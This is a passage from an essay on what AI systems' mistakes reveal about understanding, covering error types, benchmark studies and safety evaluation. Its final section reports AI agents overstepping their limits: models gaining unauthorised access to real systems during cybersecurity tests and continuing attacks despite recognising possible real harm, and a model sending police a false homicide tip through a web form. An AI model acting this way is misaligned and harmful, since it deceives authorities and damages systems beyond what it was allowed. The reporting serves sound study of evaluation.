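The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His imagined machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers who chose the conversations did all the thinking.

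The programmers could also have stored conversations that contain slips, such as a speaker who carries the hour twice when adding up a train journey. The machine would then make structure-preserving errors at whatever rate the programmers chose. So no record of mistakes, however long, can prove that the system that made them understands anything.

Block's example leaves open whether mistakes can be good evidence about systems that could actually exist. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A real system therefore has to answer questions it hasn't stored, and its mistakes may reveal how it gets from old cases to new ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that sceptics in effect treat language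 models as approximations of Block's machine. They reject this view because researchers have found more sophisticated mechanisms inside the models.

### Why related words replace each other

Language models tend to make mistakes that look sensible because of how they are trained. "Tea" and "coffee" often appear in the same contexts, such as after "She poured herself a cup of", so a model has to treat the two words alike to predict the next word well. When it gets a drink wrong, it is therefore much more likely to replace "tea" with "coffee" than with "gravel". It can do this without knowing anything about drinks.

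But opposites also appear in the same contexts. Water can be too hot or too cold, and a radiologist can report fluid around the left lung or the right. A model that relied only on the surrounding words would swap "left" and "right" as readily as "tea" and "coffee", though confusing left and right could send a surgeon to the wrong side. Comparing how often a model makes each kind of swap would therefore be more informative than counting sensible-looking mistakes.

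### Errors pulled towards common text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, showed that a model can also replace an unusual answer with a more common one. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. One message should have decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 ended it with "own". In another message, GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others".

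McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as common at the end of such a sentence. The combined odds are about 111 to 1 in favour of "own". The model may not do this calculation, but a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did whenever it can't determine the answer with certainty.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, and 13% when they were unlikely words in a jumbled order. With a rarer code, which moved each letter ten places, it sometimes produced a coherent famous quotation that had nothing to do with the message, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

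A bias toward common numbers can also produce errors that are close to the right answer. When GPT-4 had to count 29 letters, it said 30, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to 30 being more common in text. Under a map based on rough size, this error preserves structure, but the model may have been close only because a common number happened to be near 29.

These models are long out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on coded messages still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

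### Arithmetic from partial rules

A model can also get close to the right number by combining rules that each cover only part of the problem. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four older models did short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. One unit in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Other units respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. None of these units works out the answer, but together they make 158 the most likely output.

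The researchers sorted 91% of the most important units into types of partial rule, which they call heuristics. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They also compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had enough relevant rules, but those rules gave the correct number slightly less support.

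A model like this should often give wrong answers of about the right size. If the rules that settle the last digit are too weak, the rule about the range still favours numbers between 150 and 180, all within 22 of 158. A wrong answer in that range would look like a slip by someone who understood subtraction.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account of how models add. It reports that three models use a single method for all sums, representing numbers as points on a spiral and combining them much as one adds hours on a clock face. Nikankin and colleagues also studied one of the three, GPT-J. A model could use both methods, and either could produce a wrong answer of about the right size.

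Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that crude rules can lead to mild mistakes in another task. They asked small models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models were nearly always right when one length was much greater, and made most of their mistakes when the two were close. Someone who saw only the mistakes might conclude that the models had a slightly imprecise sense of length.

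Two yes-or-no cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, predicted the models' answers better than the true difference in length did. For one model, these cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences on close comparisons, while the true difference explained 2%. The cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit. Asking the model to compare 110 cm with 120 cm would help to show whether the close lengths or the conflicting cues caused the mistake, since the difference is still 10 cm but both lengths are in centimetres.

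### When familiar patterns break the structure

Two other studies give some support to the premise about pattern-matchers. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested whether it assigned a higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Early in training, it gave the ungrammatical version a higher probability for 33 of 67 types of sentence. For 24 of these, it still did so on average over the last part of training.

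One type included the pair "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". Only the first is grammatical, but "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. The researchers judged that the frequencies of neighbouring words could explain 12 of the 14 types of failure that were suitable for checking, and all 30 of the suitable successes. They based this on inspecting the sentences and had not yet built a word-pair model to confirm it. If they are right, reliance on these frequencies produced both the right answers and the structure-breaking errors.

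Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people and language models make similar mistakes about everyday causes. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models often chose "warmer", although the soup wasn't on the stove. When the scenario was about coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", compared with fewer than 1% when it was about stew.

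These errors keep the familiar connection between stoves and hot food but lose the food's location. Some people may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove for a reason. Inattention can't explain all the mistakes, because people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session.

The researchers then switched off the parts of the models that responded to particular objects, such as soup or stew, which made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the parts that responded to relations had less effect than switching off parts at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern-matching for everyday reasoning. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90%, well above people's 71%, and their errors were less like people's.

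This makes it harder to treat pattern-matching and competence as opposites. The people who expected the stew to get warmer surely know how stoves work and could probably see their mistake if someone pointed it out.

### Answering the famous riddle

Like Köhler's apes, AI models make habit errors, in which they use a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. This is possible because there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the number of fish to four, so that four people could have one each and there was no trick. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 100 people.

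| | Famous riddles | Altered riddles | All riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

Models and people had nearly the same overall scores, but the models did better on the famous riddles and people did better on the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. If a model still answers "grandfather, son and grandson" to the altered fish riddle, one fish is left over, so the answer breaks the riddle's structure even though it sounds clever.

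To test whether the models had memorised the famous riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the altered version wrongly. This suggests the models were recalling many of the answers.

The researchers kept the models' extended reasoning switched off. As with the coloured-grid puzzles, the mistakes might change if the models had more time to reason. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles correctly.

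In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. Prompting for more structured thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

### Questions that separate surface from structure

The altered riddles suggest the best reply to the case against the test. A pattern-matcher's mistakes preserve the structure when questions that look alike have similar answers, so a tester should choose questions that look alike but need different answers. On these questions, relying on surface similarity leads to mistakes that break the structure.

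In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight undergraduates and eight physics PhD students to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had taken one course in mechanics, tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or ramps. The PhD students grouped them by the principle needed, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects were different. If the helpline machine answered physics questions and judged similarity the way the undergraduates did, it would often pick a stored problem that needed a different principle.

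Suppose a textbook contains this problem: "A 2 kg block slides down a smooth, straight ramp that slopes at 30 degrees. What is its acceleration?" The answer is 5 metres per second squared, if we round the acceleration due to gravity to 10. The test question is: "A 2 kg block starts from rest and slides down a smooth, curved ramp 5 m high. How fast is it moving at the bottom?"

The two problems share a block and a ramp but need different principles. The slope of the curved ramp keeps changing, so the block has no single acceleration. The simplest solution is to use the conservation of energy:

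1. At the top, the block's energy of height is its mass times gravity times the height, or 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 joules.
2. At the bottom, all of this has become energy of motion, which is half the mass times the speed squared. Half of 2 is 1, so the speed squared is 100.
3. The speed is therefore 10 metres per second.

A stone that falls from a window 5 m up hits the ground at the same speed as the block reaches at the bottom of the ramp, although the stone problem has no block or ramp. The structure the two problems share is that the speed depends on the height, not the mass. To check whether someone's answers keep this structure, we need at least two more versions of the problem, one with a higher ramp and one with a heavier block.

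| Method | 2 kg, 5 m high | 2 kg, 20 m high | 4 kg, 5 m high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses energy correctly | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Uses energy but forgets the square root | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Repeats the number from the straight ramp | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplies the two numbers in the question | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Someone who forgets the square root gives the most inaccurate answers, but those answers rise with the height and ignore the mass, so the errors preserve the structure. Repeating the number from the straight ramp gives a much closer answer to the first question but ignores the height. Multiplying the two numbers gets the first question right, so the error in the method shows up only in the other versions.

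Questions like these don't stay useful for long, because once published they can end up in a model's training data, and a model may learn a new shortcut that works on all of them. The tester also has to guess which surface features a model relies on. A good check would be to give the questions to a system known to rely on surface matching. If its errors still preserve the structure, the questions don't distinguish surface matching from understanding.

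### Could enough partial rules amount to understanding?

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT, an older language model that often judged that one sentence followed from another because they contained the same words. This rule works for many pairs but wrongly implies that if the dog chased the cat, the cat chased the dog. The paper argues that a rule that works only in a few kinds of situations can't explain success across many. Some philosophers would say that a large collection of such partial rules is only a better imitation of understanding.

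Beckmann and Queloz reserve the highest of their three kinds of understanding for a model that replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that connects them. But they hold that such procedures coexist with simpler rules in the same model. One of their examples is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. It kept an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered the record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely on this record less, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

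On this view, it is more useful to ask what a model relies on for a particular task than whether the whole model understands. Some partial rules are also closer to understanding than others. A model that picks the length with the larger number is using a feature that has little to do with which length is greater, but a model that knows roughly where the answer to 226 − 68 must lie has captured part of the relation that makes 158 right. A set of rules like the second could be an incomplete form of understanding, and testing them on new cases would show how incomplete.

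Storing more cases can hide the lack of a rule. If the helpline machine had an answer for every 100 grams from 1 kg to 10 kg, it would never be more than 2 minutes out, and no caller would notice its mistakes. But it would still give 100 minutes for the 2 kg chicken that had already been in the oven for an hour. It would need nearly 22,000 more entries to cover every such question to the minute, while a cook who knows the rule only has to subtract the time already spent.

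## Does a mistake no human would make show a lack of understanding?

Judging understanding by mistakes assumes that a competent system's mistakes mostly preserve the task's structure. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually write a verse in it, and even a bad line will probably end in something close to a rhyme. But in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that the language model GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. It then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

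The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. They call it potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

### Why exams work on people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we can trust it anyway because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to detect the misunderstanding.

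An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels any relevant text 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (an invalid use). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way could answer entirely correctly. In symbols, if f is an interpretation that people hold, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from f\*.

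Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, and a model uses a shortcut that no person would use. The table shows which of three poems each rule accepts as a haiku.

| Rule | 5-8-5, about a bus | 5-7-5, about a bus | 4-6-4, with the word "blossom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | Yes | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (human mistake) | Yes | No | No |
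| Any three lines (human mistake) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any poem with the word "blossom" (model's shortcut) | No | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself because only people who know the correct rule reject it. The model also rejects it and passes the exam, but gets both of the other poems wrong. An exam designed for people can therefore mislead us about a model that misunderstands in ways people don't.

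### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. The table shows how often the models failed at a task after defining the concept correctly.

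| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate on that task. A model that guessed yes or no would be wrong half the time, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The models gave the fewest wrong answers on classification, though the doubled rate makes it look like their worst task.

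A single definition may be too weak a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a pupil use the concept a few times. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystones that included some correct classifications. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent.

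The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in only 1.5%. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, with 33% of its grades wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's.

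In one example from this check, Claude correctly said that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count any such disagreement as a failure to understand the concept. But this disagreement could also be a slip in counting generations, which people make too.

### Would people do better?

The claim that no human would make a particular mistake needs evidence about humans. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would avoid, rather than with people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, could be hard for people.

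People can also define things they can't reliably recognise. A student may know that a prime number is divisible only by 1 and itself, and still call 51 prime because it looks prime, even though it is 3 × 17. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the idea of a keystone, pointing out that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without a deep understanding.

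The objection is right about people, but it doesn't show that the models understand. If students and models can both recite a definition without being able to use it, a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in either. The results show that, for these seven models, the ability to define a concept was a poor guide to the ability to use it.

Newer models still make odd mistakes about definitions, though some of these mistakes come from knowing a lot. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models noticed errors that researchers had planted in definitions. No model noticed the error in 69 of the definitions, 62 of which had structural faults, such as a missing qualifier. For example, one definition of "conversational" left out that the interaction is between the user and the system.

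Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition of how pages are loaded into a computer's memory. In its reasoning, it said the pages are loaded "only when they are referenced", which the definition had left out. It evidently knew the right definition but didn't notice that the one it was given was different. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such omissions hard to spot. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison with people who overlook a typo in a predictable sentence.

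### Do people and machines get the same pictures wrong?

To find out whether a model's mistakes are human-like, researchers need people's answers to the same questions. Image recognition has the best data of this kind. Researchers usually compare the answers by error consistency, the measure introduced in *Beyond accuracy*. It is kappa applied to whether two observers are both right or both wrong about each picture. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

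chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems each get 90 out of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 81 pictures and both to be wrong on 1, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, they share four mistakes instead of the one expected by chance, and the error consistency is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. A fifth shared mistake would raise the score to 0.44, so scores based on few mistakes are unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem.

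One test in *Beyond accuracy* used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33, while ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored only 0.07 with people. But ResNet-50 scored 0.71 with CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network that was no more consistent with people than ResNet-50 was. The researchers concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies. They also noted that a high score wouldn't prove two systems use the same strategy, because different strategies can lead to the same mistakes.

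A model can also get a low score for human-likeness because it is better than people at the task. Suppose people get 75% of some distorted pictures right and a model gets 99% right. Even if people also got every picture the model missed wrong, the error consistency would be only 0.06. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's score has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores from 2020 at least partly to differences in accuracy.

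The scores have risen since 2020 but mostly remain below people's agreement with each other. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on large sets of web images, reports scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

In earlier comparisons, nobody knew how much blur was equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by grading each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy. They left out distortions so severe that people were only guessing. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Among models trained on pictures alone, the older convolutional networks were more human-like on mild distortions, and the newer vision transformers were more human-like on severe ones. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other.

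Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong label. This measure is more useful than error consistency for judging whether a mistake preserves task-relevant structure, because it depends on which wrong answer was given. When the distortion was a loss of contrast, people and models could agree closely on which pictures were hard but still give different wrong answers. With mild distortions, several models came close to people on this measure, perhaps because a slightly degraded picture can lead many observers to the same wrong answer.

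The models in that comparison were mostly older ones. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people. 34 models were more accurate than the people. Four of those were also about as consistent with people as people were with each other, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level.

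So a highly accurate model can still make human-like mistakes, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee them. On the coloured-grid puzzles, too, a classifier could barely tell the more accurate models' errors from people's. But Athreya and Malladi found that the models that behaved most like people on one task often weren't especially human-like on another. Human-like errors on silhouettes therefore don't show that a model's errors are human-like in general.

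### "Buttercup" for "butterfly"

People with aphasia offer another comparison because they make many mistakes when they name pictures. Researchers at the University of South Carolina added random noise to LLaVA's weights and compared its mistakes with those of stroke patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports that for 79.5% of 278 patients, some noise setting produced about the same mix of answers as the patient gave.

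But a model could produce the same mix of mistakes as a patient while failing on entirely different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore used data from 88 patients to check whether each type of mistake occurred on the same pictures for models and patients. In the table, the counts come from the 278 patients and the correlations from the 88.

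| Type of mistake | Example for "butterfly" | Average per patient, out of 175 pictures | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meaning | "moth" | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| Related meaning and sound | "dragonfly" | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Related sound only | "buttercup" | 20.3 | 0.11 |
| Unrelated word | "hammer" | 10.7 | 0.44 |
| Made-up word | "flitterfly" | 14.0 | 0.35 if it sounds like the right word, 0.08 if not |

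Yang and colleagues had predicted the mismatch on words like "buttercup", since LLaVA doesn't encode speech sounds. But made-up words that sound like the right word did match, so the difference between meaning and sound doesn't fully explain which mistakes matched. The model and the patients tended to have trouble with the same pictures but made different mistakes on them. Apart from giving no answer, the most common type of mistake on a picture was never the same for the patients as for the model.

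In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on patients to predict the location of brain damage from the mix of mistakes a patient makes, then gave it LLaVA's mistakes. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted damage resembled that of patients with similar mistakes more closely than expected by chance.

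Fridriksson and colleagues say that this doesn't imply that the model and the brain work the same way. The evidence may be even weaker than it looks, because an invented list of mistakes that resembled a patient's would probably pass the same test.

The patients' mistakes are a problem for the assumption that competent systems' mistakes mostly preserve task-relevant structure. Excluding pictures they didn't name, only about 17% of their mistakes were related in meaning to the right word. Damage of this kind largely spares the ability to recognise objects and affects some step between knowing what an object is and saying its name, so a patient who says "buttercup" may know perfectly well what a butterfly is.

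A tester could check this without words, for instance by having the patient match the butterfly to a picture of either a caterpillar or a worm. The assumption is safe only when nothing else interferes with how someone expresses what they understand.

### When the test causes the mistake

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that many strange mistakes by machines have a cause other than a lack of understanding. Babies, for example, drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. They still seem to know something about gravity, since they stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them an object that floats without support. Firestone recommends making the same allowance for machines and describes several cases where doing so changed the interpretation of a mistake.

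Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. The network receives every pixel, while a person sees the picture through an eye that blurs fine detail. When researchers put a simulated eye in front of the networks, fooling the networks took changes large enough to make the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance. More recently, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found that blurring pictures makes models' answers more like people's.

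In another case, networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which had no option for a picture of nothing in particular. When researchers made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison may even require different pictures for people and networks. People can recognise a plane from a small piece of a photo, but suddenly can't if the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks showed the same sudden drop when researchers chose the pieces by testing networks. In an earlier experiment, networks seemed to get worse only gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way, but the researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people.

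A language model can fail a question because of how it is asked. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes an experiment on whether models know that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it gave a higher probability. In another experiment, people did better than models on sentences nested inside each other, but only the people had received training for the task. When a different researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

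A model can also learn a general rule and still make mistakes because something else overrides it. The same paper describes small networks that learned a rule for a type of addition but still got answers wrong, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered. A tester who saw only the mistakes would conclude that the networks had never learned the rule.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* also argues that a model may be competent in a way that people aren't. If a model adds numbers by a method that no person uses, the method should be judged by whether it works on new numbers. An unfamiliar method would probably also produce unfamiliar mistakes, as when models misalign long numbers by the width of the chunks they receive them in.

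*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says that researchers who expect near-perfect accuracy from a model may be comparing it with an idealised person.

These arguments may explain GPT-4o's failed rhymes, since it learned from written text and may have only indirect information about how words sound. But it apparently identified the failed rhymes afterwards, so it must have had some information about the sounds. Perhaps it chose each word without checking it against the earlier lines. To test this, we could ask the model to list suitable rhymes before it writes, or to correct the verse afterwards. If it still couldn't produce a rhyme, this explanation would be much less plausible.

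Some failures remain after testers have made such allowances. Firestone's example is an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks had to classify two shapes as the same or different. The networks did little or no better than chance at this task, which is trivial for people. Fine detail couldn't explain the failure, and people and networks had the same two possible answers. Firestone concludes that this difference between people and those networks was probably deep.

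### Human-like or not, preserving or breaking

Both human-like and strange mistakes can either preserve the structure or break it, which gives four combinations. In the table, the task is to name a picture, and the structure map returns the broad kind of thing it shows, such as an animal, plant, vehicle, fruit or tool. The butterfly mistakes are of kinds that people with aphasia make. The other two, which Firestone mentions, were made by image-recognition networks.

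| | Preserves the structure | Breaks the structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | "Moth" for a butterfly | "Buttercup" for a butterfly |
| **Not human-like** | "Snowplow" for a school bus lying on its side on a wintry road | "Power drill" for an orange |

A language model could produce "moth", which looks like the best evidence of understanding, in the same way as it could produce "coffee" for "tea". The person who says "buttercup" may know what the picture shows, even though that answer doesn't preserve the structure.

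A person would be unlikely to call the bus a snowplow, but a snowplow is also a large road vehicle. Köhler would have seen this as a mistake that can count in a system's favour, like the chimpanzee's attempt to stick a box to a wall. However, the network may have ignored the vehicle and responded to the snow. A tester could check by showing it the same bus lying on a beach. If it answered "truck", it would probably have recognised a vehicle both times, while "sandcastle" would suggest that it was relying on the background.

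"Power drill" is the only one of the four mistakes that is both strange and unrelated to the right answer. It still doesn't prove that the network understands nothing about oranges, because the network made this mistake only after someone had slightly altered the picture to fool it, and it would normally have classified the picture correctly. The case for a lack of understanding would be much stronger if the network also called ordinary oranges power drills.

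Even when a strange mistake has a cause other than a lack of understanding, it should make us more careful about relying on tests designed for people. A driving examiner doesn't need to check that a learner who stops at a stop sign would also stop at one with a sticker on it, but someone testing a self-driving car does, because a sticker that a person would ignore might change what the car's software recognises.

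## Could classifying mistakes improve safety evaluations?

Safety evaluators want to know whether an AI system will fail in untested conditions, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone would notice in time. The kinds of mistakes a system makes might help answer the first question, since a system that grasps the relations behind right answers should handle new cases better. Those mistakes are a much weaker guide to harm and detection.

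Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to calculate doses of a drug that comes in 100 mg tablets. The right dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 20 kg child needs one tablet and a 40 kg child needs two. One model sometimes uses 10 mg per kilogram, which doubles the dose. Another sometimes prescribes 200 tablets, whatever the child weighs. If the structure map returns whether the dose rises in proportion to weight, the first model's errors preserve the structure and the second's break it. But the first model's errors are more likely to reach a patient, because a busy pharmacist might well hand over two tablets instead of one, while no pharmacist would hand over 200 for one child.

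Suppose each model makes 20 of these errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists catch 95% of the absurd doses and 40% of the doubled ones (all these figures are invented). One absurd dose would get through, compared with 12 doubled ones. But 200 tablets could do far more harm than two, so the evaluator has to multiply how often each kind of error happens by the share of cases people miss and the harm each missed case does. Knowing whether an error preserves the structure doesn't provide any of these numbers.

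If the map were stricter and required the dose to be within 10% of the right one, both errors would count as structure-breaking. A safety evaluation needs a map that includes whatever the harm depends on, as the surgeon's map had to include left and right. That map may differ from the one that best tests understanding.

### Mistakes that people miss

There are few real figures for how often people catch each kind of error. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) of how people judge chatbots' answers, three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written which. The three rounds had ten questions about real events, seven about everyday problems, and six designed to mislead the chatbots, for instance by asking about things that didn't exist.

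One of the misleading questions was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini described the summit, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources that covered the topics but not the event. Le Chat used the rules for flights to answer a question about delayed buses. Gemini's answer to the bus question was 1,551 words long and Le Chat's was 386. The extra length gave the evaluators more to check but didn't make Gemini's answer proportionally better.

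The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

This is suggestive, but the study was small, and the evaluators all belonged to the research team. The rating form changed between rounds, which may explain some of the change in the evaluators' behaviour. The chatbots date from 2025.

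An answer can look plausible without preserving the structure. The invented summit seemed plausible but was wrong about the only thing that mattered, whether the event had taken place, and the medicine label read fluently but omitted the crucial "not". Errors that do preserve the structure are nearly always plausible because they keep the sense of the right answer, so reviewers may miss them. An evaluator could measure this risk by planting both kinds of error among correct answers and counting how many of each the usual reviewers catch.

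### The right skills and the wrong aim

An AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, can also keep all its skills while pursuing something its makers didn't want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a well-known case in which an agent was trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

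While the coin stayed at the end, going right was a shortcut that always led to it, so there were no failures of this kind to classify until the coin was moved. The agent's failures would then count as structure-preserving under a map based on getting past obstacles, but as structure-breaking under one based on collecting the coin.

Newer agents have failed in a related way by continuing their assigned task when they should have stopped. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its assessment of such incidents that September, Anthropic wrote that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given",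 and that in some cases they tried to stop the task.

Anthropic also altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. The danger came from attacks that worked, so counting technical mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic described a simpler case in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips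 to the police.

The model wrote that it might have information and could "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

The model filled in the form competently. Its message suited the page, used the right street and gave no personal data. One detail was wrong, since the page contained no description for anyone to match. The serious fault was that the model had seen nothing and should not have sent the police anything. A grader who checked only the form-filling would have missed this and rated the message nearly perfect.

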